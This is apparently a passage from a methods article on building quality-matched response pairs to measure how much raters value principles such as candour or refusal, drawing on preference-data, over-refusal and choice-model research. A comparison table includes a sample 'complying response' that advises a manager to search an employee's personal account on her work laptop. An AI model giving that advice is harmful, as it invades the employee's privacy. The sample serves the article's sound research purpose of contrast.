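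A direct comparison between the two rewrites would still need careful interpretation, because they may also differ in quality. The criteria called for statistics and evidence from real pilot schemes in an answer about universal basic income, and for at least three conversation starters and a short script in an answer to a parent who wanted to talk to a child about being gay. These additions make an answer more useful as well as closer to what participants value. But every revision of the quality-only response aimed at helpfulness, so it could easily have ended up better in other respects. Giving both responses the same number of rewrites equalises the effort spent on them, but not necessarily their quality.

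### A refusal with as much substance as the other answer

Refusals are harder to match because the principle requires one response to withhold something. But a refusal can still be detailed and useful, and two refusals of the same request can differ a good deal in quality. In an example from Hitzig and colleagues, a user wants to adopt a child from Guatemala with forged documents and bribes. Two versions of GPT-5 both refuse and describe lawful options at length. The one that also names the likely criminal charges and recommends a Guatemalan lawyer met all four of the participants' criteria for that prompt, while the other met only two.

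Suppose a manager asks, "I think someone on my team is passing our client list to a competitor. How can I read her private messages to find out?" The principle is "do not help someone read another person's private messages without permission". A bare "I can't help with that" would give the manager no help, so the refusing response below offers lawful alternatives.

| Part of the plan | Refusing response | Complying response |
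|---|---|---|
| Opening | "I won't help you read her private messages, but you can still find out." | "Her private messages may be the quickest way to find out." |
| A way to investigate | "Ask IT to check, under your monitoring policy, who has exported the client list this month." | "If her personal account is open on her work laptop, search it for the competitor's name while she's out." |
| Protecting the list | "Limit access to the client list while you check." | Same wording |
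| What to do next | "Write down what you find, with dates, and take it to HR before you speak to her." | Same wording |
| Length | 56 words | 56 words |

Each response gives the manager one way to investigate and the same advice about what to do with the results. The refusing response doesn't lecture the manager or accuse them of bad intentions, so raters are less likely to vote based on tone. It also says openly what it won't do. Raters might have preferred partial compliance, but only because it would have hidden the refusal they are supposed to judge.

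The remaining difference is that only the complying response gives the manager what they asked for, and no rewrite can remove that difference without also removing the refusal. A record of exports could show that someone copied the list, but not that she sent it to a competitor, so the manager might reasonably see it as second best.

How closely the two responses can match also depends on the request. This manager has a legitimate worry that the company can investigate in other ways. If the manager only wanted to know who the employee was dating, there would be no lawful alternative to suggest, and an honest refusal could offer much less. A dataset containing only requests with good alternatives would therefore make refusing look easier than it is.

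### Improving the weaker response

When one response is still better, the developer can close the gap by improving the worse response or damaging the better one. Damaging the better one is tempting because it is easy. In the tenant's case, the developer could delete the law and the steps from the confident answer until it had as little detail as the original hedged one.

The two answers would then be equal, but neither would be any use to the tenant. Raters' votes wouldn't show whether people accept an admission of doubt in an otherwise good answer, which is what the developer needs to know. Some raters might also care less about candour when neither answer gives them anything to rely on.

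A developer can also easily overcorrect by adding a clumsy sentence, an obvious mistake or a rude remark to the confident answer, which may make it worse than the candid one. Even raters who don't care about candour would then tend to vote for the candid answer, and their votes would be wrongly counted as support for the principle.

A chatbot trained on pairs in which the overconfident answer is also clumsy may learn only to avoid clumsiness. The overconfident answers most likely to mislead people are fluent and detailed, and the training data wouldn't contain any.

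The principle-violating response should be the best answer a capable AI would give if it ignored the principle. The developer should then improve the principle-following response as far as the principle allows, by adding the missing law, a useful next step or a clearer explanation. If the principle-following response is still less useful, the developer should leave the gap and record its size with separate quality ratings.

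## How can response pairs be selected, balanced and checked for equal quality?

Rewriting can't always make two responses equally good. A developer can instead write many responses on each side and keep the pairs that are close in quality, or accept quality gaps and make them favour each side equally often. Both methods require measuring quality, and measurement errors can bring the confound back.

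### Choosing pairs from many candidates

To test "say plainly when you are unsure" on 100 legal questions, a developer could choose pairs like this:

1. For each question, list the facts and steps that a good answer should contain, before reading any answers.
2. Ask one model for 20 candid answers and 20 confident ones.
3. Score every answer from 1 to 10 on correctness, relevance, completeness and clarity, ignoring whether it admits doubt. Count its words and the listed facts it contains.
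4. Compare every candid answer with every confident one, which makes 400 possible pairs, and discard those whose scores differ by more than half a point.
5. Keep the closest remaining pair, choosing a good pair over a poor one if two are equally close. If no pair remains, drop the question and record that.

To judge correctness in step 3, the scorer should check the legal rule and the advice, but not mark an answer down for sounding too sure, because the principle is about overconfidence.

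The list in step 1 also prevents the scorer from reading the question differently for each answer. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, had a language model classify each request once and use that classification for every response to it. A chatbot trained on the resulting labels refused harmless requests 3 percentage points less often than one trained on labels made by reclassifying the request with each response. They call this comparison exploratory.

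The table uses invented numbers to show what the selection might achieve. A standardised difference is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the candidates. The standard deviations here are 1.2 points, 40 words and 1.6 facts.

| Measure | All candidates (candid / confident) | Standardised difference | Selected pairs (candid / confident) | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
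| Quality score | 6.1 / 7.3 | −1.00 | 6.8 / 6.9 | −0.08 |
| Length in words | 85 / 130 | −1.13 | 104 / 110 | −0.15 |
| Relevant facts | 3.0 / 4.6 | −1.00 | 3.6 / 4.2 | −0.38 |

A common rule of thumb treats differences below 0.1 as negligible. The difference in quality scores is now below 0.1, but the candid answers still contain fewer facts. Presumably some of them scored as well because they were written more clearly. The developer could also require both answers to contain the same number of facts, although fewer questions would then produce a pair.

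Developers who want a generally better chatbot usually pair a strong response with a weak one rather than matching responses for quality. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) reports that better-written prompts raise the quality of both the best and the worst candidates. A developer who finds too few pairs of equal quality could therefore start by making the prompts clearer.

### The gap that noisy scores hide

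Two answers with the same score aren't necessarily equally good. The candid answers in the table averaged 6.1, so one that scored 6.9 was either unusually good or scored too high by chance. A confident answer with the same score was either unusually poor for that group or scored too low by chance. Across many such pairs, some of the scores will be wrong in these ways, so the confident answers will still be better on average.

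If the errors are random and the scores on each side roughly follow a bell curve, the remaining gap is

hidden gap = (1 − reliability) × gap before selection

Reliability here is the share of the variation in each side's scores that comes from real differences in quality. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* finds the same fraction in a related problem from medical statistics. When a measurement had a reliability of 0.2, the estimated effect was 80% too small.

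The gap before selection was 1.2 points. Suppose that one point equals one unit of quality in the earlier choice model, with βv = 0.8 and βq = 1.0. If the developer matches the scores exactly, the votes would be:

| Reliability of the scores | Hidden gap | Votes for the candid answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 55% |

Every row of the balance table would look perfect despite the hidden gap. Averaging several independent scores reduces this gap. If one score has a reliability of 0.7, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.88, and the hidden gap falls from 0.36 to 0.15. Starting with a smaller gap also helps, so selection works best on candidates that a model has already written from a shared plan.

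Quality is also harder to score consistently than most other features. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three AI judges assessed translations and summaries. They agreed almost perfectly on which responses were refusals (0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and fairly well on which contained disclaimers (0.75 to 0.80). They agreed only coarsely on quality, and the researchers dropped quality as a measure.

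### When an AI scores the quality

Averaging doesn't remove an error that a scorer makes every time. Lyu and Rahmani cite research on two AI judges that gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again (reliability above 0.95) but still strongly favoured responses because of their position.

A preference for refusals would be a more serious problem here. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) had two AI models judge the same pairs that people had voted on in Chatbot Arena, covering ethical and technical refusals. The models declared far fewer ties than people did, so the table leaves ties out.

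| Share of decided comparisons won | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusals | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The AI judges penalized ethical refusals much less than users did, but technical refusals only slightly less. After adjustments similar to those in Pasch's earlier analysis, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged, 23 when Llama judged and 12 when GPT-4o judged.

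If a developer used GPT-4o to match refusals with full answers, many pairs with equal scores would contain a refusal that people find clearly worse, and the confound would return. But Pasch asked the models which answer was better overall. Narrower questions, such as how many of the listed facts an answer contains, would probably reduce this bias.

Both of those judges are now old, but newer research finds related problems. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), an AI judge agreed almost perfectly with two human reviewers on whether a response helped, deflected or refused. But it found harm more often than they did, and a scorer that does the same might give a lower score to the response that complies. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses judges from two model families because a judge may share the safety training of the model it assesses.

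Hedges can produce the opposite bias. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested AI models as job interview evaluators, using hedged and confident answers with identical technical content. Llama 70B's evaluations described five of the confident answers as showing exceptional competency or deep understanding, but described none of the hedged answers as showing a clear understanding of the subject.

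Reward models are also biased measures of quality. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models. Those built on Llama favoured language about agency, while those built on Gemma favoured language about communion, even when the developers had used the same preference data and training process. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that surface features such as length and lists correlated at 0.36 with the choices of trained preference models, but at −0.12 with people's.

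*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence. GPT-5.1 and three human annotators assessed the same responses from models trained in three ways, and both ranked the same training method first for helpfulness, correctness, completeness and avoiding unwarranted refusals. But matching depends on the scores of individual responses, and scorers can disagree about many of those while agreeing on the averages.

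People should therefore score a random sample of responses from each side, and the developer should compare their scores with the AI's separately for each side. Suppose the AI scores refusals 0.8 points higher than people do, and full answers 0.1 points higher. When the AI gives both responses in a pair the same score, people would score the refusal 0.7 points lower on average. If the AI overscored both sides by the same amount, the errors would cancel out.

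The developer should also check which questions the AI fails to score. Lyu and Rahmani's model gave unusable output for 8 of 200 prompts, and all 8 were harmful requests about self-harm. Dropping such failures automatically would remove some of the most sensitive cases from the dataset.

### Training sets for a single value

Developers can also select pairs from existing preference datasets. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026) to find out how training a model on one value changes its behaviour on others. They started with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its models, such as acknowledging uncertainty and the limits of one's knowledge.

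An AI model, Qwen-3.6-27B, read response pairs from six public datasets. For each value, it judged which response followed the value better, answering A, B or "NA". A pair counted as relevant to a value if the model's probabilities for A and B differed by at least 0.5. Of 334,610 pairs, 275,377 were relevant to at least one value.

An algorithm then assigned each pair to at most one value, giving priority to the most relevant pairs, and produced 49 sets of 4,000 pairs each. The researchers describe this step as matching, but it matched pairs to values, not the two responses in a pair to each other. The selection used relevance, language, a limit of one pair per prompt and the size of each set. It didn't control for quality or length.

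Their example of the labelling prompt shows why that matters. Someone asks, "Who is music artist, Darwin or Shakespeare?", and the principle is to give accurate overall impressions. Both responses say that neither man was a musician. One adds that Shakespeare's plays often involve songs, which arguably makes the impression more accurate but also makes the response more complete. A model trained to prefer that response could learn to favour either accurate impressions or completeness.

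Training moved the models towards the intended values, closing on average between 26% and 42% of the remaining gap to full adherence, depending on the model and training method. It also changed their behaviour on other values. These side effects were very similar among the four models trained on the selected pairs with DPO (correlations of 0.89 to 0.93) and among the four trained on newly written examples (0.87 to 0.94), but less similar between the two groups (0.58 to 0.69).

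The side effects therefore depended more on the data and training method than on the model. Uncontrolled quality differences in the selected pairs could be one reason. But the two groups also differed in how they learned from their data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of quality.

*MAPES* (2026) selects pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the same six datasets, where each response has separate scores for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and following instructions. It assigns each pair to the value on which the chosen response outscores the rejected one by the most. If the chosen response scores 5 for both honesty and helpfulness, and the rejected one scores 2 for honesty and 3 for helpfulness, the pair goes into the honesty set despite the two-point gap in helpfulness.

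A stricter rule would require a large gap in honesty and no gap in helpfulness. Selecting pairs with equal scores is feasible. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) selected two sets of 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which both responses had identical scores, one set of good responses and one of poor ones. But there may be few such pairs that also differ clearly in honesty, and a five-point scale hides small differences.

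Liu and colleagues could account for quality by having their algorithm give lower priority to pairs with a large quality gap. Some values would then probably fall short of 4,000 pairs, because they had already dropped 17 of the 66 values for lack of suitable data.

### Crossing the principle with quality

A developer can also keep the quality gaps and balance them by using four answers to each question: a strong and a weak candid answer, and a strong and a weak confident answer. For the tenant, the strong answers could be the two 84-word versions written from one plan. Both weak answers would leave out the itemised list, the receipts and the photos.

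Suppose those omissions make an answer one unit worse. With βv = 0.8 and βq = 1.0 as before, the votes would be:

| Pair | Log-odds | Votes for the candid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong candid, weak confident | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 | 86% |
| Weak candid, strong confident | 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 | 45% |
| Both strong or both weak | 0.8 | 69% |

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of votes for the candid answer to votes against it. In the first two rows they average (1.8 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.8, which is βv. Half the difference between them is 1.0, which is βq. The developer learns how much raters care about candour and about quality, even though neither pair was equal in quality.

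Averaging the percentages instead would give 65%, or log-odds of 0.64, which understates the support for candour. The correct method is also fairly precise. With 500 votes on each of the first two pairs, the 95% interval for βv is about 0.65 to 0.95, compared with the roughly 0.67 to 0.93 that 1,000 votes on perfectly matched pairs would give.

The method depends on the two gaps being equal in size. If the strong candid answer were only 0.7 units better than the weak confident one, and the weak candid answer were 1.2 units worse than the strong confident one, the average would be 0.55 instead of 0.8. This could easily happen if the model writes better when it doesn't have to express doubt.

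It also assumes that raters value candour equally in good and bad answers, which they may not. Adding some pairs with two strong answers and some with two weak ones would test this. The weak answers should have ordinary omissions, not absurd mistakes, so that raters still take them seriously.

If the developer labels the candid answer as chosen in every pair, quality no longer predicts the label, so a reward model can't reduce its training error just by favouring better answers. But half of the unequal pairs would then train the reward model to prefer the weaker answer. Adding pairs that differ only in quality, with the better answer chosen, could offset this effect.

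Varying many features at once leaves few votes for each comparison. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographics, used a conjoint design, which varies several attributes of each option independently. Its 18 designs made 153 possible pairings, with about five votes on each. Testing every combination of the principle, quality, length, tone and layout, at two levels each, would require 32 versions of every answer. The developer could still pool the votes to estimate each feature's average effect, but could say little about particular combinations.

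### What readers infer from a single change

Readers may believe the same advice more in one answer than in another. Someone who reads "I can't be sure" may conclude that the AI knows little law and doubt its sentence about small claims court, even though the confident answer contains the same sentence.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this problem in political science. Researchers often change one detail of an imaginary scenario and assume that people's beliefs about everything else stay the same. Dafoe and colleagues call this assumption information equivalence:

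background beliefs with the detail = background beliefs without it

If it fails, the change in people's answers may come from those other beliefs, even when the researchers assigned the detail at random.

Researchers tested this in 2015 with 3,080 Americans, who read about a country developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it wasn't. The researchers then asked about the country's background, including its region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. In the basic version of the scenario, calling the country a democracy shifted beliefs about every one of these features toward what is typical of real democracies, because people filled in the missing details from what usually goes together in the world.

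Readers of AI responses probably do the same. If the chatbots they know tend to hedge when they lack information, a hedge will lower their opinion of the rest of the answer. A lawyer's honest "it depends" might hurt their opinion less, because people expect lawyers to say it.

Dafoe and colleagues compared three remedies, and each has a counterpart for response pairs.

| Remedy | In the democracy experiment | Result | Counterpart for the tenant's answers |
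|---|---|---|---|
| Ask people to think abstractly | Say that the situation is general and not about a specific country | No clear improvement | Tell raters to judge only candour |
| Specify other details | State the country's trade, alliances and military strength | Less imbalance on these and closely related features, but not on others | Tell raters that a lawyer has checked the advice in both answers |
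| Make the difference look accidental | An assassin's bullet kills or only wounds the president, which decides whether democracy survives | Much less imbalance on most features | Tell raters that one AI wrote both answers and a coin toss decided which would state its doubts |

The coin toss is the most promising remedy in theory, because the hedge would no longer suggest that one AI knows less than the other. But raters would also learn that the confident answer conceals doubts, which ordinary users wouldn't know, and some would vote against it for that reason. The developer would learn more about the value but less about how people react to such answers in everyday use.

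It might not work completely, either. In another experiment, people read that a company had given out its free childcare places by lottery. Winning a place still affected their beliefs about the company, perhaps because winners assumed there were many places and losers assumed there were few.

Specifying more details makes a scenario less believable. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a scenario about a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal trials matches no real country. Readers would also find it strange if an AI said it didn't know the tenant's local law and then gave the exact local deadline. Extra details can even increase the imbalance. For example, setting the scenario in the Middle East would make people infer more about religion from the word "democracy", because the two are more closely linked there.

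A failure of information equivalence doesn't always change the conclusion. People were less willing to attack a democracy in every version of the experiment, and the estimated effect was slightly larger in the version with the assassin. Whether the assumption matters depends on the question. Developers can count users' inferences as part of the result if they only want to know which answer users will choose, but not if they want to know whether people value candour.

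### Checking the finished pairs

The most direct check is to ask people who don't know the principle how competent each response seems. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) used a suitable format to validate an AI judge, showing human annotators only the question and the response, without the model's name, the experimental condition or the judge's verdict. Each competence rater should see only one response to a question, since seeing both would make the principle easy to guess. The halo effect is a reason not to let these raters also vote on the pairs.

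Raters can't be completely blind to which answer is the candid one, because the hedge is in the text. A second group could rate the same answers with the hedge removed from one and its confident counterpart removed from the other. If the remaining text scores equally but the full answers don't, the hedge is lowering perceived competence, and adding facts to the candid answer would be the wrong remedy.

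A small sample can easily miss a real gap in quality. With 20 ratings on each side, the 95% interval for a standardised difference extends about 0.6 in each direction, so there could be a substantial gap even if the measured difference is zero. With about 200 ratings on each side, the interval extends 0.2. The developer should decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, and require the whole interval to fall within that limit.

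Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, in which people answer a question about something that the change shouldn't affect. A good placebo question is about a belief that people are likely to change anyway and that could influence their choice. For the tenant's answers, the developer could ask people how likely the advice about small claims court is to be right. Both answers give that advice in the same words, so different ratings would mean that the hedge had changed how people judged it.

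*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) also checked a suspected confound by asking participants who heard responses instead of reading them to rate the audio quality. Clearer audio was associated with higher ratings of the response, but controlling for it didn't change the study's findings about order or length.

In control pairs, both answers follow the principle or both violate it, but one is better. These pairs show whether raters notice ordinary differences in quality and how much weight they give them. In the tenant's case, if that weight, βq, is 1.0, the strong candid answer should beat the weak candid answer about 73% of the time. βq also helps to interpret any quality gap that remains in the main pairs. At 1.0, a gap of 0.1 units would reduce the vote for the candid answer only from 69% to 67%.

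A few control pairs should have one obviously better response, to catch people who aren't paying attention. *Same Words, Different Judgments* paired a coherent response with a nonsensical one and excluded anyone who preferred the nonsense. *What Catches the Eye?* suggests that engaged participants should choose correctly in over 90% of pairs where one option is better in every respect, and recommends excluding people who score below 80%. Pairs of equally good answers that both follow the principle are useful too, because votes on them should split about evenly.

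As a last check, the developer trains a simple classifier to predict which response in a pair follows the principle, using only each response's quality score, length, number of facts and layout. If the responses are well matched, the classifier should be right about half the time on new pairs. With 200 test pairs, any accuracy from 43% to 57% is consistent with guessing.

Among the candidates in the balance table, guessing that the lower-scoring answer is the candid one would be right about 76% of the time. After selection, the number of facts alone would still identify the candid answer in about 60% of pairs. A classifier can also find combinations that the table misses, such as candid answers that are long but contain few facts. But it can't detect a difference that nobody measured, so the developer still needs the blind ratings.

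### Refusals with no equal counterpart

Some responses can't be matched for quality. "I can't answer that" contains no facts, steps or alternatives, so a complying response of equal quality would have to be almost useless. If the best of 20 refusals scores 4 and the worst of 20 full answers scores 6, allowing a larger score difference within pairs would produce matches, but it would also bring back the quality gap that matching is meant to remove.

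The developer can first try to get a better refusal, such as the one that gave the suspicious manager another way to investigate. The developer will probably have to ask for it explicitly. Zheng and colleagues found that nine leading models mostly refused directly or with an explanation, so generating more refusals with the same instruction may only produce more of those two kinds.

If the request has no lawful alternative, the developer can compare two refusals, such as one on ethical grounds and one on technical grounds. The developer can match these pairs closely, but they show which kind of refusal people prefer, not whether people think the AI should refuse.

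The developer could also leave such requests out of the matched set and report how many it excluded, since the remaining requests may mostly be ones where the user loses little from a refusal. The developer can still collect votes on the unmatched pairs, but should report them separately as reactions to a bare refusal.

Sometimes a model will refuse to write the response that violates the principle. Liu and colleagues excluded values for which this would happen, such as not helping to build biological weapons. A developer who tries to generate a pair for such a value may end up with two refusals.

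## Can raters or statistics separate the value from the quality afterwards?

Many developers have to work with existing votes on pairs of responses that weren't matched for quality. They can go back to raters with more specific questions, or use statistics to estimate how people would have voted if the responses had been equally good. Both approaches need information that a preference label doesn't contain.

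### Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Several projects in 2023 stopped relying on one overall verdict. Ji and colleagues built BeaverTails, a dataset in which annotators ranked responses to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A refusal could therefore win on harmlessness and lose on helpfulness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues used such labels to train a reward model for helpfulness and a second model for harm. They then trained a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit.

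Meta's Llama 2 also had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or the safety score fell below a threshold. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score.

When raters label helpfulness and harmlessness separately, they don't have to mark a refusal down on harmlessness for its lack of content. But the labels don't show how much people care about harmlessness compared with help. For example, a rater can label a refusal to write a threatening letter as the more harmless response without saying that the AI should refuse. The developers set the balance themselves, through the limit on harm in *Safe RLHF* and the threshold in Llama 2.

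The equivalent for the two answers to the tenant would be to ask raters which one admits doubt more plainly and which one is more useful. Nearly everyone would pick the hedged answer for candour and the confident one for usefulness. Because those judgments describe the answers, an analyst who wants to learn what the raters value also needs their overall votes on pairs that vary in both candour and usefulness.

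Because of the halo effect, separate ratings of candour and usefulness are less independent than they look. If the same person gives both ratings and dislikes an answer for a personal reason, that dislike can lower both and make the two qualities seem more closely linked than they are. Having different people rate each quality helps with part of this problem, because one person's dislike then affects only one of the ratings.

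Reactions that most readers share remain, though. Suppose people take 0.3 points off an answer's candour score for every point of usefulness it lacks. The hedged answer is 1.2 points less useful, so it loses 0.36 points whoever rates it. This effect is likely to be smaller if raters are asked a question they can settle by looking at the text, such as "Does the answer say what it is unsure about?", instead of "How candid is the answer?"

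Using different raters also prevents the analyst from connecting one person's ratings to that person's vote, so the analyst has to use the average rating of each response instead.

### Asking people for their criteria

More recent projects ask people what they want from a response to a particular prompt. In OpenAI's CoVal study, participants rated six criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own. After cleaning the data, Hitzig and colleagues had 986 prompts with an average of 15.4 criteria each.

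They turned the ratings into a score for any response to the same prompt. Each criterion that the response meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

and they divide the total by the highest total a response could reach. A criterion that 16 people rated at 6 on average contributes 6 × 2 = 12. One that a single participant wrote and rated at 9 contributes 9, since nobody else saw it. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that many people rated, but not in proportion to their number.

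In the follow-up study, the higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of individual votes. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of the pairs in the right order, because combining many rankings evens out individual disagreements. For the four original responses, the figure was only 61%, even though the participants had written some of the criteria themselves. Either the criteria leave out much of what influenced people, or the scoring rule weights them badly.

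An analyst could use the criteria to separate a principle from quality, because many clearly concern one or the other. For a question about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted arguments on both sides, which is a matter of balance, and statistics from real pilot schemes, which would improve almost any answer. Scoring the two kinds of criteria separately would show whether a response won for its balance or its evidence. Hitzig and colleagues suggest a similar check, removing a disputed criterion to see whether the ranking of the models changes.

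However, the criteria can still favor longer answers. Nine of the thirteen listed for the basic income question reward added content, such as a short history of the idea or examples of where governments have tried it, so a longer answer will tend to meet more of them. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that a full score could require an overly long answer, and that a model trained on the scores might learn to write checklists.

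Participants also rated the criteria after ranking the responses. Someone who had just ranked a detailed answer first may have rated detail highly to justify the choice.

Even so, the criteria suggest different public attitudes to caution than Chatbot Arena does. OpenAI scored five versions of GPT-5 against the criteria, and the lowest score went to an internal version that complies more often with potentially harmful requests. CoVal participants judged answers to a hypothetical user's request rather than to requests of their own, which may make a refusal easier to accept.

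### Asking people to rank their values

Another option is to collect data without response pairs. For the Re3Culture dataset, Yao and colleagues recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each participant chose a realistic question, picked the values that mattered for answering it, ranked them, and wrote an answer guided by that ranking. Participants didn't choose between answers, so they couldn't favor one for being longer or better written.

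An AI judge then checked whether the answers agreed with the ranked values. For comparison, the researchers swapped the top two values and kept the answers the same.

| Judgment | Participant's own ranking | Top two values swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the values and clearly reflects their order | 34.9% | 12.5% |
| Agrees with the values, order unclear | 60.4% | 72.0% |
| Conflicts with the values or their order | 4.7% | 15.5% |

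Answers agreed with the participant's own ranking in 95.3% of judgments and with the swapped ranking in 84.5%. The ranking therefore carries some information, but most answers fit both versions. High agreement was also likely from the start, because participants had just ranked the values and were supposed to follow them.

The ranking needs to concern a specific situation. Yao and colleagues also gave participants a standard questionnaire about their general values and used the answers to predict which of two values each participant would rank higher for a particular question. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rankings were most alike when they came from the same culture and concerned the same topic, so people's priorities in a deposit dispute may be a poor guide to what they want from medical advice.

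A ranking of values doesn't show how much usefulness someone would give up for candour. Developers could get closer to measuring this by adding practical help to the list, so the tenant has to rank "tells me when it is unsure" against "tells me what to do next". But the tenant would still be choosing between descriptions, without having to accept a less useful answer.

### Adding style to the choice model

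If raters can't answer more questions, the analyst can adjust the votes they have already cast. Chatbot Arena's leaderboard is the best-known example. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, introduced an adjustment called style control in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe it as adding a term to the usual formula:

P(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference)

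The strengths belong to the two models, and γ measures how much a difference in style affects the vote. The style features are length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Differences are relative, so for length

difference = (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

Comparing a 20-token answer with a 40-token one gives a value of −0.33, while comparing a 500-token answer with a 520-token one gives −0.02. The tenant's original answers, at 23 and 72 words, give a value of −0.52.

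Length had by far the largest effect of these features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the list. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time, which isn't visible in the text.

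To study a principle, the analyst adds a term for whether each response follows it, along with the best available quality scores. It matters which features count as style. Li and colleagues suggest that words associated with refusal could be one such feature. Controlling for those words on a leaderboard would rank models as if they all refused equally often. But in a study of caution, an analyst who dismissed the coefficient on those words as a nuisance would be discarding the result.

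*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) includes hedging in a model of this kind, fitted to 85,257 comparisons from the same site. An AI model labelled each response as assertive, neutral or tentative. The analysis adjusts for which models wrote the responses, and for length, layout, readability and emotional tone. It also lets people's tastes vary with the prompt. A tentative tone still lowered the log-odds of winning by about 0.22 compared with a neutral one, so a tentative response would beat an otherwise identical neutral one about 45% of the time. Voters also slightly preferred a neutral tone to an assertive one.

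This penalty is smaller than the one Movva and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena, where cautious, noncommittal responses won about 40% of the time at equal length. The penalty may be smaller because Caoui adjusts for more factors, but the two analyses also define caution differently and use different votes.

The remaining penalty may not be a reaction to hedging either. Adjusting for the model removes differences in average quality between models, but a model may hedge most on the questions it answers worst. Voters who marked down those weaker answers would then seem to dislike the hedges. Caoui raises the same problem with length, since the estimated preference for long answers is partly a preference for complete ones.

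### When the adjustment misses the gap or removes too much

The earlier choice model, with weights of 0.8 on candour (βv) and 1.0 on quality (βq) and an average quality gap of 1.2, shows how much a poor measure of quality matters. When the quality gap varies enough to estimate its effect, the adjusted weight on candour comes out at roughly

estimated weight = βv − βq × part of the gap that the adjustment misses

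| What the analyst adjusts for | Part of the gap missed | Estimated weight on candour | Implied vote for candour at equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | −0.4 | 40% |
| Length, if it accounts for half the gap | 0.6 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Quality scores with a reliability of 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 61% |
| True quality | 0 | 0.8 | 69% |

With these numbers, every adjustment moves the estimate toward the right answer, but only the last reaches it. The analyst can't tell from the votes which row applies.

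Adjusting for quality can also overcorrect. Suppose the people who score quality take off 0.3 points because of the hedge. The measured gap is then 1.5, and the analyst estimates candour's weight at 1.1, or 75% of the votes at equal quality. That estimate is too high because it treats some of the reaction to the hedge as a penalty for poor quality. Adjusting for perceived competence carries the same risk.

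Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't rule out unmeasured differences, such as a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer both longer and better. They propose randomised trials of length and formatting, which would require new responses. Generating these is often a better use of money than adjusting the old votes again.

### Refusals and the limits of existing data

Economists use discrete choice models to infer what people value from the options they pick. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) applies one to votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The model covers both people's interest in making risky requests and their choice of the best response, given that some language models may refuse.

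Researchers find that proprietary models give better responses than open-source ones but refuse more often. Weaker open-source models can therefore compete for risky requests. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, proprietary models might gain an even larger share of the market.

This separation helps leaderboard readers, because a model that loses on risky requests may be strict rather than less capable. It doesn't explain why users dislike refusals.

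Requests that lead to refusals also differ from other requests. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses the randomness in chatbot responses to address this. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so the comparison can hold the request almost constant. The study uses conversation logs from 15 models and measures whether the user sends another message.

For Koala-13b, an older open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. Adjusting for the prompt reduced the difference to about 3 points, which was not clearly different from zero. People who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever the response, so the unadjusted figure overstated the effect of a refusal. For the original GPT-4, the adjustment made much less difference, and users were still 17.4 points less likely to continue after a refusal.

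The method fails when a model refuses too predictably. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and its estimated chance of refusing was above 90% for nearly half of them, which left too few answers to similar prompts for a precise estimate. Kireyev points out that the models an operator most wants to check may be the hardest to measure, because they are the strictest.

The same would happen with candour if one model hedged on every legal question and the other never did. Before adjusting, an analyst should try to predict from the prompt alone whether a response follows the principle, and exclude the prompts where the prediction is almost certain. The result applies only to the remaining prompts, which will often be borderline cases.

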